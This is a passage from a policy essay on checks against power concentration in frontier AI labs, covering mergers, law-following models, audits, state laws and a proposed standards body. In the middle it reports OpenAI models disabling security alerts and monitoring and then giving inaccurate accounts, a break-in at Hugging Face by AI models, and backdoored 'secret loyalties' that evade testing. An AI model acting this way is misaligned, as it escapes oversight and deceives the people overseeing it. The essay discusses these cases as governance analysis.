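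The effect on China is unclear. Pooling American chips could increase the US lead and leave more time for safety work just before superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan. An American government that had merged the labs to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

The main argument against a merger is that it would concentrate power. No other Western lab would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else, and it would be closer to the government, since one project could get much more of the president's attention than each of five could. Congress could write safeguards into the project's rules, but Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Competition is harder to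 abolish than those safeguards, because rivals act in their own interests regardless of the rules.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain. Much depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a fifth but added five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship:

| Risk of losing control of AI without a merger | Reduction from merging | Added risk of dictatorship | Net effect |
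|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 5 points | 3 points worse |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points better |

Forethought's researchers put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks it is 50% could accept the rest of their argument and still want a merger.

### If one project ended up governing the world

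Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what kind of project would be best if a very large intelligence explosion made the first project to build AGI a de facto world government. A company would first have to overcome its own government, which might hastily take over the company without involving allied countries.

This possibility makes Forethought more favourable to a project run by several democratic governments, so that the others could object if one became authoritarian. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government. The satellite organisation Intelsat began with a similar interim agreement in 1964. Countries left out would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the models or attack.

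Forethought wants each member to have a fixed share of the votes, because if votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Large countries would still have more votes than small ones, partly to persuade the United States to join.

Suppose the United States has 45% of the votes and its three partners have 20%, 20% and 15%. Under simple majority rule, the United States needs one partner's support, and the three partners together can outvote it. If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, the United States needs two partners, but the partners can no longer outvote it. The higher threshold makes it harder for a US president to misuse the project, but also harder for the partners to stop something the project is already doing.

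The partners' votes may not matter if all the data centres are in one country and its president ignores the result. The partners would need something the president couldn't easily seize, such as control over the supply of chips or the machines that make them.

The note on world government covers only one scenario and leaves out many other considerations, so it doesn't mean that Forethought now favours centralisation. Forethought's earlier paper describes a compromise in which a central project would train the general models and test their safety, then share slightly weaker ones with private companies to adapt and sell.

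Another proposal in that paper would keep the labs separate but limit the leader's advantage. The leading lab would have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips. On the growth estimates given earlier, it grows roughly 9- to 180-fold a year, so a tenfold gap corresponds to about five to twelve months of progress. The rule would change little today, when followers are three to ten months behind. If a fast takeoff raised effective compute tenfold in a month, buyers would be only about a month behind.

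### Eight checks on separate labs

Most other proposals leave the labs separate and address at least one of the five claims:

| Proposal | Claim it would weaken | Who objects or has reason to | Adopted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell outsiders any model used internally | Labs know things others do not | Labs with a lead, people worried about misuse | By nobody |
| Models that obey the law over their owner | AI replaces people who can refuse | Leaders who want complete obedience | No law requires it |
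| Written limits on helping anyone seize power | AI replaces people who can refuse | The same leaders | By Anthropic |
| Disclosure of internal deployment | Labs know things others do not | Labs protecting trade secrets | By California, in confidence |
| Outside audits and whistleblower protection | Labs know things others do not, and checks fail | Companies that lobbied against California's bill | In part, by law and by promise |
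| Several suppliers for government AI | Governments and labs depend on each other | Officials who want one loyal or simple system | By the Pentagon, in part |
| Competition law | Few labs can reach the frontier | Companies that want to merge or sign exclusive deals | Already law, but slow |
| Public ownership stakes | Checks fail, if the shares carry enough votes | Existing shareholders | No large public stake in a frontier lab |

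### Selling outsiders what a lab uses itself

Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same capability level, but notes that a closer race leaves less time for safety work and that the balance would be hard to engineer. One of the rules she suggests instead would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to offer its internal "Model 2" for sale in July 2026, and OpenAI the unreleased model that wrote its mathematics papers. Other labs and government testers could then have examined both models directly, and the public would have known what the models could do.

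A lab could evade the rule by charging an absurdly high price or selling a weaker version under the same name. Cotra says a third-party auditor would have to verify compliance. The auditor could compare the models on sale with the lab's computing records. If 40% of the lab's computing went to a model that customers couldn't buy, the auditor could ask what that model was. Cloud companies could confirm the total from their own records of what they rent out.

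The rule would work better against secrecy than against a lab's advantage in compute, since the lab could still run far more copies of a model than its customers could.

### Models that refuse their owners

Cotra also wants companies to train models to obey the law when it conflicts with the company's orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the legal case in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warn about "AI henchmen", agents that follow their owners' orders even when those orders are illegal, and suggest that governments in particular should use only agents that refuse illegal orders. This would restore some of the protection that leaders remove when they replace soldiers and officials with machines.

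The Pentagon demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which a law-following model would in theory allow. The Pentagon's worry about models shutting down during an operation would still apply. The law is also a limited safeguard against a ruler who can change it. For example, a parliament that has lost its independence can make it legal to arrest the opposition.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, covers part of this gap. Claude must never help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the people gaining power are using a fair process, are accountable and are acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such help as a conscientious soldier might, for reasons close to the fourth claim.

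But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, and the document covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. The constitution also lets a private company decide what counts as legitimate power, although most people would probably prefer that to a model with no such limits.

Testing whether a model follows rules like these is hard. If it breaks them in one situation out of 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of catching a violation, and it takes about 30,000 tests to reach 95%. If it breaks them only when somebody enters a secret password, random tests will almost certainly miss the problem.

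Auditors would therefore need to check the training as well as the finished model. Cotra wants internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to retrain a model secretly, and Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties. For example, a lab could require two people to approve each change to the training data and keep records that neither could edit.

AI systems shouldn't be able to edit those records either. 虎嗅网 reports that in October two OpenAI models wrongly switched off security alerts and connections to monitoring tools while helping to repair systems, then gave accounts that didn't match what they had done. OpenAI had no good explanation, and the incidents don't show that the models meant to avoid oversight.

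### Disclosure, audits and whistleblowers

California has gone furthest in requiring labs to reveal how they use models internally. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Those summaries are confidential, so voters don't see them. The maximum fine per violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every seven minutes in the third quarter.

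The law didn't cover the most prominent incident of its first year, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill in 2024.

Technology companies had lobbied to weaken SB 53 too, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments reduced the number of employees who could get whistleblower protection. The protection now mainly covers people whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who found a secret loyalty while fixing the training software might not qualify.

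Employees have good reason to want clearer rules. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information improperly with outside organisations, and 龙 reports that some of their colleagues privately doubted the company's commitment to safety. The company may have been right about those three, but other employees who saw the firings will probably be more careful about talking to outsiders.

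By mid-September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

How well these laws work depends on details that officials are still settling. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices about how to carry out SB 53 to affect AI governance worldwide.

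The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for the military or national security. Governments could therefore replace soldiers with AI without oversight under the Act.

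Congress could undo some of the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal bill that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. California lawmakers introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight when their new session opened in December, in response to the year's incidents. The federal bill could conflict with some of these if passed as written.

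### Suppliers, competition and shares

Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Whether this helps depends on how the systems work together. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of selling a model with a secret loyalty. If any one model can launch an attack alone, using three suppliers is worse than using one, because the chance that at least one model is disloyal rises from 5% to 14%. If an attack requires at least two models to agree, the chance that at least two are disloyal is 0.7%.

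A parliament or an inspector general could check the contracts fairly easily. Confirming that the models were independent would be harder, since one lab might train on another's outputs. The Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, but later blacklisted Anthropic, which left it with one fewer supplier.

Competition law can stop a merger or an exclusive deal. In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. Enforcers can also demand internal documents to check compliance. But lawsuits take years, and competition law can't make training cheap enough for thirty labs to afford. It also restricts agreements among rivals, so labs that agreed to slow down together might need an exemption, and the "Demis plan" would almost certainly need one.

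A public ownership stake could give citizens some of the profits and perhaps a say in decisions. The News International reported in October that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. If Anthropic made a profit of $100 billion a year and paid it all out, the fund would get $5 billion, or about $15 per American. A 5% stake also wouldn't let the fund outvote the other shareholders.

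A "golden share" gives a government a veto over certain company decisions. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, and the president exercises most of its powers. A golden share in a frontier lab would restrain the lab's executives, but it would also strengthen the head of state unless Congress or an independent board held the share.

### A standards body without a government overseer

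Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The idea comes from a proposal by Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also support independent evaluators working inside the labs.

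The labs have modelled the new authority on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves most of its rules. The authority would have three founders and no government overseer. Stan notes that its enforcement powers are still undefined.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, reports that a draft White House order for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

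Members of the working group still disagree about whether the authority should test models itself or leave this to others. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members doubt it has enough resources. An authority with its own testers could learn a lot about unreleased models, but its founders would control the budget. If it only certified auditors, the labs would still be choosing who was qualified to audit them.

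The working group has considered former officials from both parties as leaders. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. These names suggest what kind of authority the group wants, but it hadn't approached everyone on its list, so the authority it gets may be different.

The authority would probably weaken the claim that labs know things others don't, because incident reports and outside tests would reveal more. It would also give a few companies a permanent role in setting terms for everyone else. The White House accord has the same problem, though it at least involves a government that voters can remove.

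### Britain's Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to take the lead. On 30 November he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
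2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Openness and independent checks would make labs less secretive, but none of the aims limits what governments do with AI. A president who replaced reluctant officials with a perfectly obedient model could claim to meet the first aim.

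Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has offered to evaluate companies' models. It has the expertise, but the US government's attempt to withhold new models from it earlier in 2026 shows how much it depends on American goodwill. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

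Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the announcement and planned to speak to Altman. A prime minister should consult AI developers before writing AI standards, but these conversations also mean that the main international proposal for checking the labs began with private calls between a head of government and the labs' leaders.

### Whether the rules entrench the labs that help write them

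Anthropic recently sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require at least two independent safety assessments a year. The bill would let the Commerce Department stop a lab from training or using a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Zuckerberg and Huang argue that rules like those Anthropic wants would burden new developers too heavily and amount to "regulatory capture", 龙 reports.

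The cost argument is right about small companies. A $20 million assessment would be less than 0.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, but a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget.

The labs reply that good rules exempt small companies. Amodei made this argument in October 2025, when a White House adviser accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He pointed out that SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that size can afford an audit, and the cost of training keeps out far more newcomers than these rules do. Zuckerberg and Huang also have interests at stake, since Meta would face the new rules and Nvidia sells chips to the labs.

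Their objection is stronger when it concerns who writes the definitions, because the planned standards authority would decide which models need assessment. 李 reports that it probably wouldn't assess Meta or many open-weight developers at first, but might later, and that some people fear they will have little say in the rules. Three closed labs could sincerely conclude that releasing weights is dangerous and set a standard that also removes their cheapest competitors.

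A government regulator with seats for users and smaller developers would reduce this problem, especially if companies could appeal to a court. But Anthropic's bill would also give the commerce secretary clear authority to do something close to what Lutnick stretched export law to do in June. Congress would need to say what evidence a secretary must show, how long an order lasts and who can overturn it.

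*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) suggests judging AI rules by how they divide power among people, the state, companies and AI systems. It calls for several overlapping authorities that can check one another. Many of these proposals fall short of that standard. An inspectorate moves power from companies to states, and a lab-run authority leaves it with companies. Whistleblower protection gives some power directly to ordinary employees, but California lawmakers have already narrowed it.

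### Spreading capability without spreading misuse

Altman said on a podcast in August that fear of losing control of AI could lead people to accept control by a few. He worried that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears*, reads the remark as aimed at Amodei. In July, Anthropic declined to endorse open-weight models while other companies were defending them. OpenAI has released two open-weight models but keeps its most powerful models closed.

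The disagreement would matter much less if every AI skill were equally useful for attack and defence. If 1,000 organisations get a model that can find serious software flaws, and 999 use it to fix their own systems, the remaining one could still attack thousands of others that haven't installed the fixes. One dishonest user does far less damage with a model that helps people contest a tax bill.

Cotra's rule on selling internal models has this problem. If Anthropic had been required to sell Mythos to anyone while using it internally, attackers could have bought it before defenders fixed the flaws it found. If Anthropic had stopped using Mythos because of the rule, those flaws would have stayed hidden until someone else found them.

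A lab can reduce the danger by selling access to a model instead of its weights, because it can then monitor customers and cut them off. It can also give testers and defenders access first and everyone else later. The delay needs a firm end date, because otherwise it could easily become permanent. There is a good case for giving everyone access to general abilities, such as writing, coding and legal research, with little or no delay.

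Somebody has to decide which organisations count as defenders and get access to the most dangerous AI abilities. Anthropic made that decision itself in Project Glasswing, and the White House reportedly made it for several labs in July. An independent panel could decide instead, publishing its criteria and hearing appeals from organisations it turned down. The panel would still be a small group with control over a powerful technology, so its members should serve short terms and have no stake in a lab.
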